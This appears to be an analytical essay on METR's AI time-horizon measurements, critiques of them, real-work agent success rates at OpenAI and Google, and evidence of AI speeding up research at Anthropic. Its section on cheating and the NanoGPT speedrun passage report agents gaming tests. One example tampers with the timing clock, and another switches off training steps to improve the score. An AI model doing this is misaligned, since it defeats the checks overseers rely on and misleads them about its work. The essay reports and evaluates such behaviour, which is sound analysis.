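Nathan Witkin mainly objects that even METR's long tasks are too tidy. Kwa and colleagues had looked into this by rating their longer tasks on 16 factors that make work messy, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes as the agent works. No model had succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of these tasks, and Witkin argues that METR could have made this its main result.

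METR responds that although models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, they had improved about as quickly on the messier half as on the tidier half, with no sign of levelling off. If that continued, messiness would delay agents but not stop them. The 30% figure is also old, since it comes from models released by early 2025, when the best horizon was under two hours. But software could mark even the messiest tasks METR used at the time, so we can learn little from the matching trends about work that software can't mark.

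Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people, and that the people it timed were not typical of those who do such work. In the 2025 paper, people made 286 successful attempts at the longer tasks, roughly three for each task that METR timed. In the January 2026 revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest take.

Who the testers were matters more for the level of the horizon than for its growth. METR's contractors were skilled, but each task was new to them. To measure how much this slowed them, METR gave a few real problems from its own code to both contractors and the people who maintain that code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

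METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. If newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long on every task as people who knew the project well, a 12-hour horizon would cover only 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work by someone who knew it well. That is a large difference, but agents would make it up in 8 to 15 months if their horizon doubled every 3.6 months. The ratio comes from a small number of problems, and it could be lower on long tasks, because someone who works on a project for a month gets to know it.

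### Human time as a measure of difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus makes a more basic objection to using human time to measure how difficult a task is for a machine. People can quickly do some things that are hard for AI systems, such as solving simple problems about space and moving objects, and AI can do in moments some things that would take a person months. In his article on Mythos, he says a 16-hour horizon is no evidence that a model could watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discuss its plot sensibly, or do most other things that people can do in 16 hours.

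METR agrees that horizons vary greatly from one field to another, and expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It defends measuring tasks by how long they take humans only within its own collection, where the logarithm of that time accounts for about 80% of the variation in how often models succeed. METR could instead have ranked tasks by how often models fail at them, but a score on that scale wouldn't help someone decide what to delegate.

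In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this defence using results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, METR's assumption is close to correct. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

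The flat stretch in difficulty makes the recent growth more impressive. According to figures in Lee, the horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Most of that rise was in the flat stretch, between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in ability could move the horizon a long way, yet each doubling still took more than six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, which reached 12 hours, the whole rise was in the region where difficulty increases steadily, and each doubling took about 3.4 months. So the flat stretch cannot explain why growth has been faster since 2024. It does mean that horizons between 2 and 30 minutes were never very precise.

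### Wide ranges and higher standards

The best agents fail few of METR's tasks, which makes their horizons hard to estimate precisely. The January 2026 revision gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% range of 170 to 729. The top of that range was 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times on the old tasks. Opus 4.6 followed one month later, and the top of its range was more than five times the estimate. METR staff described that measurement as extremely noisy, as a caution against treating one high point as proof of an acceleration.

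METR has more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single point. If the sample happens to include tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, and the growth from one to the next stays about the same. An independent check supports this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without assuming that METR knows exactly how long each task takes people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable:

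- If the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that defeats some people is harder than the successful times suggest.

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks. If so, METR's times for the long tasks would be too short for an ordinary professional, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR reports. Kwa and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The doubling time was around 70 days, about half the figure from METR's own tasks over the same period. They suspected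 that the people who estimated times for SWE-bench had underestimated the easy repairs.

Marcus also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Few people would leave work to an employee who got half of it wrong. He wants to see results at 95% or 99%, which METR doesn't publish. On the fitted curve, Opus 4.6 reaches 95% only on tasks of about 5 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 20 seconds. Figures this low are good reason to doubt the curve's accuracy at high success rates, as well as the agent's reliability. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones would distort the result. If a faulty marking program rejected correct work on one task in fifty, an agent that did everything right would score only 98%.

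METR also points out that the 80% horizon has grown at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days in the 2025 paper, and expects the same at higher success rates. That is a reasonable guess, but it is untested at the success rates that matter most. An agent that runs a payroll, for example, needs to be right far more than 80% of the time unless someone else checks the result.

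The chart also lacks some models because METR tests only those it has time for. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. In March 2026, it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

### Cheating

An agent can also get a high score by cheating. An agent told to make a program faster might instead alter the clock that times the program. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. For the January 2026 revision, METR repaired or removed several of the tasks that made cheating easy.

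METR checks for cheating before it publishes a horizon. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, staff look for others by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. These checks can miss cheating, and they probably work less well as tasks get longer, because a week's work leaves a far longer record in which a shortcut can go unnoticed. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures can also make an agent look less able than it is, because it might have finished the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there.

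Cheating should count as failure when we judge whether an agent can work independently. A person who leaves an agent alone wants the work done, and an agent that can fool a marking program might also fool its owner. The time horizon measures what agents can do when their work is reviewed, so it depends partly on the reviewers.

### What agents finish alone when software can check the work

Nobody corrects an agent during METR's tests, so each success without cheating shows an agent working independently on a task someone else specified. The tasks agents can finish this way grew from ones that take a human a few minutes in 2023 to ones that take about a week in November 2026. Objections about testers, messy tasks and high standards mostly lower the estimate of how long a task agents can finish. None has yet come with evidence that growth is slowing.

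Progress seems to have been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML V2, a test in which models work without outside tools. Epoch AI had little early data for WeirdML V2 and could have missed a change there. Still, developers have put most of their reinforcement learning into programming and mathematics, so we would expect this pattern if training on checkable work produces most of the gain.

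Agents may do badly even on a task that software can check perfectly, if the easy gains have already been made. In July 2026 METR tried a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, at a cost of roughly $2,500, and that most of this time went on ideas that failed.

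Six models started from a record set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement beyond random variation. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, though many were not very original. METR describes the human cost as very uncertain, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, GPT-5 made no progress in the contest, even though it could finish software tasks of about three hours half the time and the contest's measure of success was as clear as any in METR's collection. Unlike the contest, which rewarded new ideas, most of METR's tasks only require an agent to reach a standard that somebody has already met.

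The trend is good news for the accounting software firm that wants to move its product to a new database, if it has tests that can catch a lost invoice or a wrong balance. An agent can then work through the move, run the tests, and fix what it broke. Without such tests, an engineer would have to check the result by hand, and METR's horizon does not estimate how often that engineer would find a mistake.

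## Whether test results carry over to real work

An agent taking one of METR's tests gets a complete description of the job and a fixed standard for success. Office work seldom comes with both. Someone who asks for a repair may leave out a fact that everybody on the team knows. Understanding AI adds that people may change the goal halfway through a project, and may still disagree at the end about whether the work was good. Outsiders had almost no figures for how often agents succeed under these conditions until September 2026, when OpenAI published some from its own research staff. Google followed in October.

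### How OpenAI scores its agents

OpenAI's researchers don't write a scoring program before asking an agent for help, so for its September report the company used another AI agent to classify what had happened in their sessions. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and counted only those whose outcome it could establish. If a researcher asks an agent to repair a training run that keeps crashing, and the next launch works, the task can be counted as a success. A request for comments on an experiment plan may have no identifiable outcome, in which case it is left out. The counted tasks probably resemble METR's more than the staff's work as a whole does, so the published success rates may overstate how well agents perform.

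The November report uses a stricter standard than the September data, which included many successes that needed a person's help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that the November rates are for tasks completed without human intervention. Leaving out tasks in which a person intervened is right for judging independence, but it may sometimes understate the agent's ability. A researcher who interrupts to try a better idea may spoil a run that the agent would have finished.

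OpenAI estimates that, by this standard, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. Their completion rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, so they did better on these tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March.

### Watching a training run and writing server code

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives two rates between the extremes in OpenAI's summary.

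| Work given to the agent | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Grouped more broadly, the results for August to October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, TechRadar reports.

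In tests, agents do best on tasks where a computer can check the result. Yet OpenAI's agents did worst on server code, even though a program can check much of what matters about it, such as whether it runs and how fast it responds. A likely reason is that new server code has to fit into a large system that many people have built over years. Monitoring a training run requires much less of an agent, because somebody else has already set the run up and the agent mainly has to notice when something goes wrong.

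This unevenness persisted despite high test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model the company released in September 2026 scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A month after the release, the company's agents were still failing at three-quarters of the server code its researchers asked for.

The differences between kinds of work also make the rise since March harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the rise may not come from better models. If agents did only the jobs with the highest and lowest success rates in the table, and monitoring, the highest, grew from 30% to 50% of their tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 52% with no change in the model. The September report found a similar shift between January and August, with notable increases in monitoring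 and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates.

But a change in the mix is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Even in this extreme example, monitoring's share would have to grow by 43 percentage points to produce a 23-point increase. People also give better agents harder jobs, which holds the success rate down. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had submitted at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. If OpenAI's researchers also began giving agents harder jobs, the agents may have improved faster than their success rates did.

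### Who had the ideas

An agent could complete every task it receives without helping to decide what a laboratory should try. OpenAI therefore also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to people, though agents had helped carry the ideas out.

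The pretraining researchers for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, the researchers responsible for post-training and for safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

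This evidence is thin because it consists of a few people's memories of a collaboration, and people may remember their own part best. Still, it fits the Princeton experiment, in which agents carried out research well but chose directions badly. The pretraining researchers' answers suggest that AI's first contributions to ideas come through conversation with a person who can recognise a good suggestion. That is useful to a laboratory, but it is some way from AI working independently. One OpenAI researcher still thought people were better at choosing ideas, but had no confidence that this would last long.

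### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the boom in solar power, explained his doubts about recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he then used the new company data to challenge the charts on which many forecasts depend. He found that in ordinary use, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI.

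The OpenAI figure already includes an allowance in the agents' favour. Naam raised the success rate to account for requests that were too vague for anyone to carry out, requests that were impossible, and failures of tools that the agents depended on.

By his calculation, the horizons inferred from capability indexes are 33 times longer than these lengths of real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google, which puts them at roughly nine hours and six hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the real lengths by a factor of more than 100.

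Google's figure makes it less likely that the gap comes from a quirk of OpenAI's records, but its chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's research from end to end, although it is automating some parts. That is consistent with the short horizon. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the assessment of automated research was new. He also writes that the model is a substantial advance for Google but not enough to make him switch from rival models, so the nine minutes may understate what the best agents could do in the same offices.

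Some of the gap probably comes from how people measure task length. METR's contractors, who were new to each project, took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for people who know its code, a job it counts as 16 minutes would have counted as 80 minutes to nearly five hours in METR's collection. That would shrink Naam's gap from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Horizons inferred from an index may also be too high, as Todd's was for Claude Mythos Preview.

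The correction for familiarity depends on whose time OpenAI was estimating, and the September report describes it only as the time a human would take. If the estimates are for a capable newcomer, METR's times already use the same standard and the gap is real. Naam puts the difference between newcomers and experts at up to tenfold and argues that it's too small to explain what he found. A tenfold correction would still leave gaps of about 3 and 4 times, down from 33 and 41. If the gaps stayed that size, they would delay a forecast by months instead of years.

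Naam argues that the gap between test results and real work is growing. He writes that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

### What OpenAI's two bands imply about growth

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check, but it relies on two pairs of numbers from one company, so it can show little more than the general size of the growth.

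The geometric midpoints of the two bands, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, serve as their typical task lengths. In March the odds of success were 0.30 to 1 in the shorter band and 0.15 to 1 in the longer, so doubling the length halved the odds. METR's formula assumes that each doubling cuts the odds by the same factor at every length, which puts the 50% horizon, where the odds are even, at about 50 minutes. In October the odds were 0.85 to 1 and 0.54 to 1, which puts the horizon at about 2.2 hours. The horizon therefore grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months.

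The same curves also give a horizon at 80% success.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

So the results support Naam on the slow growth at 80%, but they also show fast growth at 50%. The two rates differ because the agents' odds of success rose more on the longer tasks (3.6-fold) than on the shorter ones (2.9-fold). If that pattern extends down to 15-minute jobs, the agents hardly improved on those.

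The 50% row is more reliable than the 80% row. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% or 37% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would still be between 2.1 and 2.3 hours, but the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 10 to 24 minutes. Naam's figure is better evidence for the 80% level because he also used results for shorter tasks. His 16 minutes agrees with the 80% figure here partly by luck, since only his includes the allowance for bad requests.

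That allowance affects the estimated growth rate even more. If one request in five is hopeless, no agent can succeed at more than 80% overall. With those requests excluded, the 80% horizon in the same data rose from 19 to 44 minutes, doubling about every six months. If instead one request in ten is hopeless, it rose from 15 to 26 minutes, doubling about every nine months. Naam reports that uncertainty about such cases does not much change his conclusions. He may be right, but the growth rate at 80% depends heavily on the share of hopeless requests, which is hard to know.

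Extending each line to a 40-hour working week shows how much the choice between them matters. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes that doubles every 19 months reaches 40 hours around the end of 2037, which is too late to count as "near" if that means within ten years. If a fifth of requests are hopeless, the 80% horizon for the rest reaches 40 hours in the second half of 2029. The 50% horizon reaches 40 hours in the summer of 2028 if it keeps doubling every five months, and a working year in late 2030.

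At 50% success, the evidence from real work pushes the forecasts later but does not overturn them. In METR's latest tests, the best public agents can complete tasks that take close to a working week, about 18 times OpenAI's real-work figure of 2.2 hours. In early spring, the best test result was 12 hours, about 14 times the 50 minutes that OpenAI's March figures imply. These comparisons mix different companies' models, but they suggest that the gap between test results and real work is large and growing slowly.

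The success rate an agent needs depends on how closely someone checks its work. An engineer who reviews everything can get a lot of use from an agent that succeeds half the time, if failures are easy to spot. Someone who wants to let an agent work unchecked needs a much higher rate, so the slower and less certain of the two lines is more relevant to whether AI can operate independently.

### Developers who could not tell they were slower

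Agents that cannot finish a job alone may still save people time, but people can misjudge whether they do. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

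The trial's speed result is now out of date, because the developers used tools from February to June 2025, when the best time horizon in METR's tests was under two hours. The trial is still a warning about self-reports. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. This shows that researchers value agents very highly, but the developers in METR's trial also valued their tools.

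METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but could not complete it as planned. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR (2026) explains that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others took part but held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, METR will measure no benefit, although AI has cut the total time by a quarter.

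Agents have also made it harder to time a task. Someone might run four agents at once on jobs that would each have taken an hour and a half by hand. If each agent takes three hours, each job takes twice as long as before, but all four are finished in three hours instead of six. At OpenAI, about two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest times in October 2026.

After its second trial, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, as quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents* (2026). Bowley points out that METR did not claim the 18% gain in productivity that some people took from the raw data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February is a little firmer, saying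 that the data suggest newer models cause "material acceleration". The trial's failure also shows that developers had come to depend on AI, even if they were wrong about how much time it saved them. In 2025, they would work without it for an experiment, and within a year many would not.

According to the title of a March 2026 note listed in the same progress report, many code changes that pass the SWE-bench repair tests would not be merged into the main program. An agent's job ends when its change passes the tests, but in a software project somebody must then decide whether to accept the change and maintain it for years. An agent that passes every test can therefore still leave its users with a lot of work.

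### Agents against an expert's budget

METR's expenditure horizon avoids some of these problems by comparing costs instead of times. METR tried it out on the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model. The speedrun is closer to real research than most tests are, because people had competed in it for two years before METR used it to measure agents.

To compare the models with people, METR had to put a price on human work. According to The Decoder, it interviewed two of the most active contributors and, separately, had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each past improvement. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, both methods gave about the same price for each 1% gain in speed. Even the best model stopped being better value than a person at $3,300, while METR estimated that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest in total.

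Agents were thus good value only for the first small improvement. They also tried several times to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the end, which improved the contest result but would have been useless in practice. The contest's maintainer did praise one clever optimisation by GPT-5.5.

These results are already old and are best read as a measurement of agents in the first half of 2026. The strongest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come with no instructions. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% by late July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. Skill at working out a game's rules by trial and error might help an agent find new training methods, though nobody has shown that it does.

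It also left out the arrangement that laboratories use, in which a researcher decides when to involve an agent. METR expects that a researcher who makes those decisions well would achieve more per dollar than a researcher or an agent working alone. But METR is not certain, because in some of its earlier work people with AI did worse than people without it. To find out, it would have to compare the same researchers with and without agents, and the second developer trial shows that recruiting people for such an experiment has become hard.

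### Four thousand mathematics problems

OpenAI's agents finish about a third of office jobs that would take a person most of a day. Yet in October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model produced research mathematics on a scale no mathematics department could match. Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems.

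The October run is better evidence on this question than the more famous proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach to that proof, so it shows what a mathematician and a model can do together. In the October run, people chose the problems and, in most cases, contributed nothing else until the manuscripts were finished.

The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. An employee with that record would lose the job, because someone would have to check thousands of pieces of work to find the few hundred good ones. In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. The Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. People had to read the other 400 or so, which is slower. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had withdrawn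 three manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after posting them.

Automatic checking works even on results that nobody could read. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that the first version of the Riemann proof, which a program checked, had 17.4 million lines, and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

So the short horizons in Naam's data do not reflect a general limit on how hard a problem AI can solve alone. A mathematics problem comes with a complete statement, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. An AI that solves just one such problem in ten can still be extremely useful. But a researcher who asks an agent to change the server code needs that particular change to work. The request describes only part of the system, and a bad attempt can break something for everyone else.

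Some office work could be reorganised to look more like mathematics. The accounting software firm could run twenty agents on copies of its database, test the results and keep the best. This would help when an agent fails on some attempts, but much less when it fails on every one. Someone who understands the business would still have to write the tests or check the ones an agent wrote.

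## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

An agent at an AI developer may write the code or run the experiments behind the next model, so a good agent can help produce a better one sooner. An agent that moves an accounting firm's database does nothing to improve the next agent. Forecasters need to know how much agents are already speeding up AI development before they extend any trend.

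Suppose people improved models at a steady pace from 2023 to 2025, and AI has since taken over part of the work. A trend line fitted to those years would underestimate later progress, and the error would grow as AI improved. But if the recent rise came from a one-time event, such as an unusually large training run, a line fitted to the past year alone would overestimate later progress. The difference soon adds up, since a company working at twice its old pace makes as much progress in two years as it used to make in four.

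### How unaided work limits the gain

A research project includes writing code, thinking of ideas, waiting for experiments and talking to colleagues. Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of this work by a factor of *s*. A project that used to take a year now takes (1 − *f*) of a year for the part AI doesn't help with, plus *f*/*s* for the rest. The whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

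If AI speeds up half of a project's work tenfold, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would still take half its original time.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

The formula above assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they usually do more of whatever has become faster. A researcher who can get working code in minutes may try ten ideas instead of spending a week choosing one. In a July analysis, Kwa (2026) uses a family of formulas from economics that includes this one as the extreme case, where more of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. In a common middle case, called Cobb–Douglas, doing half the work ten times as fast makes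 the whole 3.2 times as fast (the square root of 10).

Making researchers faster speeds up research by a smaller factor if they still have to share the same chips. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the size of this effect. He thinks the pace of research is roughly proportional to staff speed raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power raised to the power 0.45. If everyone worked four times as fast with the same chips, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. He also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster research doesn't affect, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. To double the pace of overall progress, staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for staff speed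 too. With those values, staff would have to work about 4 or 21 times as fast, respectively, to double the pace.

Research also gets harder as people use up the easy improvements. A feedback loop sustains itself only if each gain in ability leads to another at least as large. Naam calculates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that to happen. In the simplest case, this means that a 10% gain leads to a further gain of 1% or 2%, then to a much smaller one, and the total levels off between 11% and 12.5%. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reached a similar conclusion in September from a rough calculation with existing data, but found that the loops seem to be getting stronger. AI can therefore make research much faster without causing runaway acceleration.

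### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of the direct evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR asked whether progress had sped up, how much of the change came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it soon.

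Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of what it could see. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount agents had spent on them. Anthropic also provided a history of its training efficiency, its staff numbers, a record of which staff had contributed to which advances, the amount of computing power it used for training, and its spending on running agents. METR read internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. It held about 15 interviews on topics agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive subjects. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

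METR's main public measure was Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that, by this measure, Anthropic had made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. According to Rodriguez, almost every version still showed progress about twice as fast as before.

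The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical error in the index. Taking the interviews and other data into account as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project came to accept the doubling, though they still disagreed among themselves. They had reason to expect a smaller change, because diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power should make a large acceleration hard.

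METR is confident that training compute did not cause the line to become steeper. Anthropic was using more compute every year, which surely helped its models improve. But compute could explain the steeper line only if its growth had also sped up, and METR found that it had not.

METR estimates, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae. The percentage applies only to the increase in pace, so if Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra year. Without that help, the company would move at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). AI's full contribution is somewhat larger, because the staff already used some AI before October 2025.

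The timing gives some support to this estimate, because the index began to rise faster around when Claude became able to write code for hours by itself. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubted that these could have sustained it for a year. One researcher told METR that Anthropic had found very promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which worked.

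But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed a lot to the faster pace in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that, in the spring, Anthropic credited human effort for Claude Mythos Preview's jump in ability. The timing of the speedup is therefore weaker evidence for AI's role than the fact that the speedup lasted.

AI has sped up research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully independent contributions mattered much less, though METR saw some signs that they would soon matter more. By the company's own figures, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. Even if agents did that quarter instantly, research overall would be only a third faster under the strict bottleneck formula. Much of the speed-up must therefore come from help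 with work that people still lead. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

METR also looked for anything that might halt progress in the next 12 months. It considered training methods, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no clear bottleneck, though it had little confidence in this finding. It also could not rule out much faster progress within six months.

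### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can't see the detailed list of data METR received, the analysis of possible bottlenecks, or most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say where they relied on evidence Anthropic had removed.

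Readers can therefore examine the rise in the index and debate its shape, but they have to trust METR about its cause and about the lack of bottlenecks. METR says the public must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together.

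Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. McCandlish thinks this was right but says the company is still weighing the decision. The proposals for compulsory disclosure would reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust.

METR had already seen the removed material, so the removals could not have distorted its own view, though anything Anthropic never showed METR could have. METR made its judgement independently but depended heavily on Anthropic for the facts. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also collected data and did some of the analysis.

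*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points to METR's close ties to the industry and to the timing of the report, which appeared two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may well like a company whose products help improve themselves. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. McCandlish says the work began earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress. The timing is a good reason to want the evidence published, but it does not show that METR's estimate is too high.

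### Other explanations for the steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the index may show a single jump. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for this, Ord finds that progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because a trend can include one unusually large step without being steeper overall.

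Estimates from so few models depend heavily on when the analyst assumes the change happened. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that in the spring, Anthropic's index had become either 1.86 or 4.28 times as steep, depending on the date chosen. Later models have made the estimate more stable, but they have not settled whether the change was a jump or a lasting acceleration. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair, but only METR and Anthropic can check it.

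Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have started from behind, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. Naam thinks catching up accounts for much of the acceleration in the public record. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result by checking it against public data, but the check convinced him.

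A company that is only catching up with its rivals should slow down once it draws level. Anthropic's three unreleased models are better than anything the public has used, and they still fit the steeper line. Catching up is therefore unlikely to explain the whole past year, though it may explain the beginning. Rivals have unreleased models too, so outsiders can't tell exactly when Anthropic drew level.

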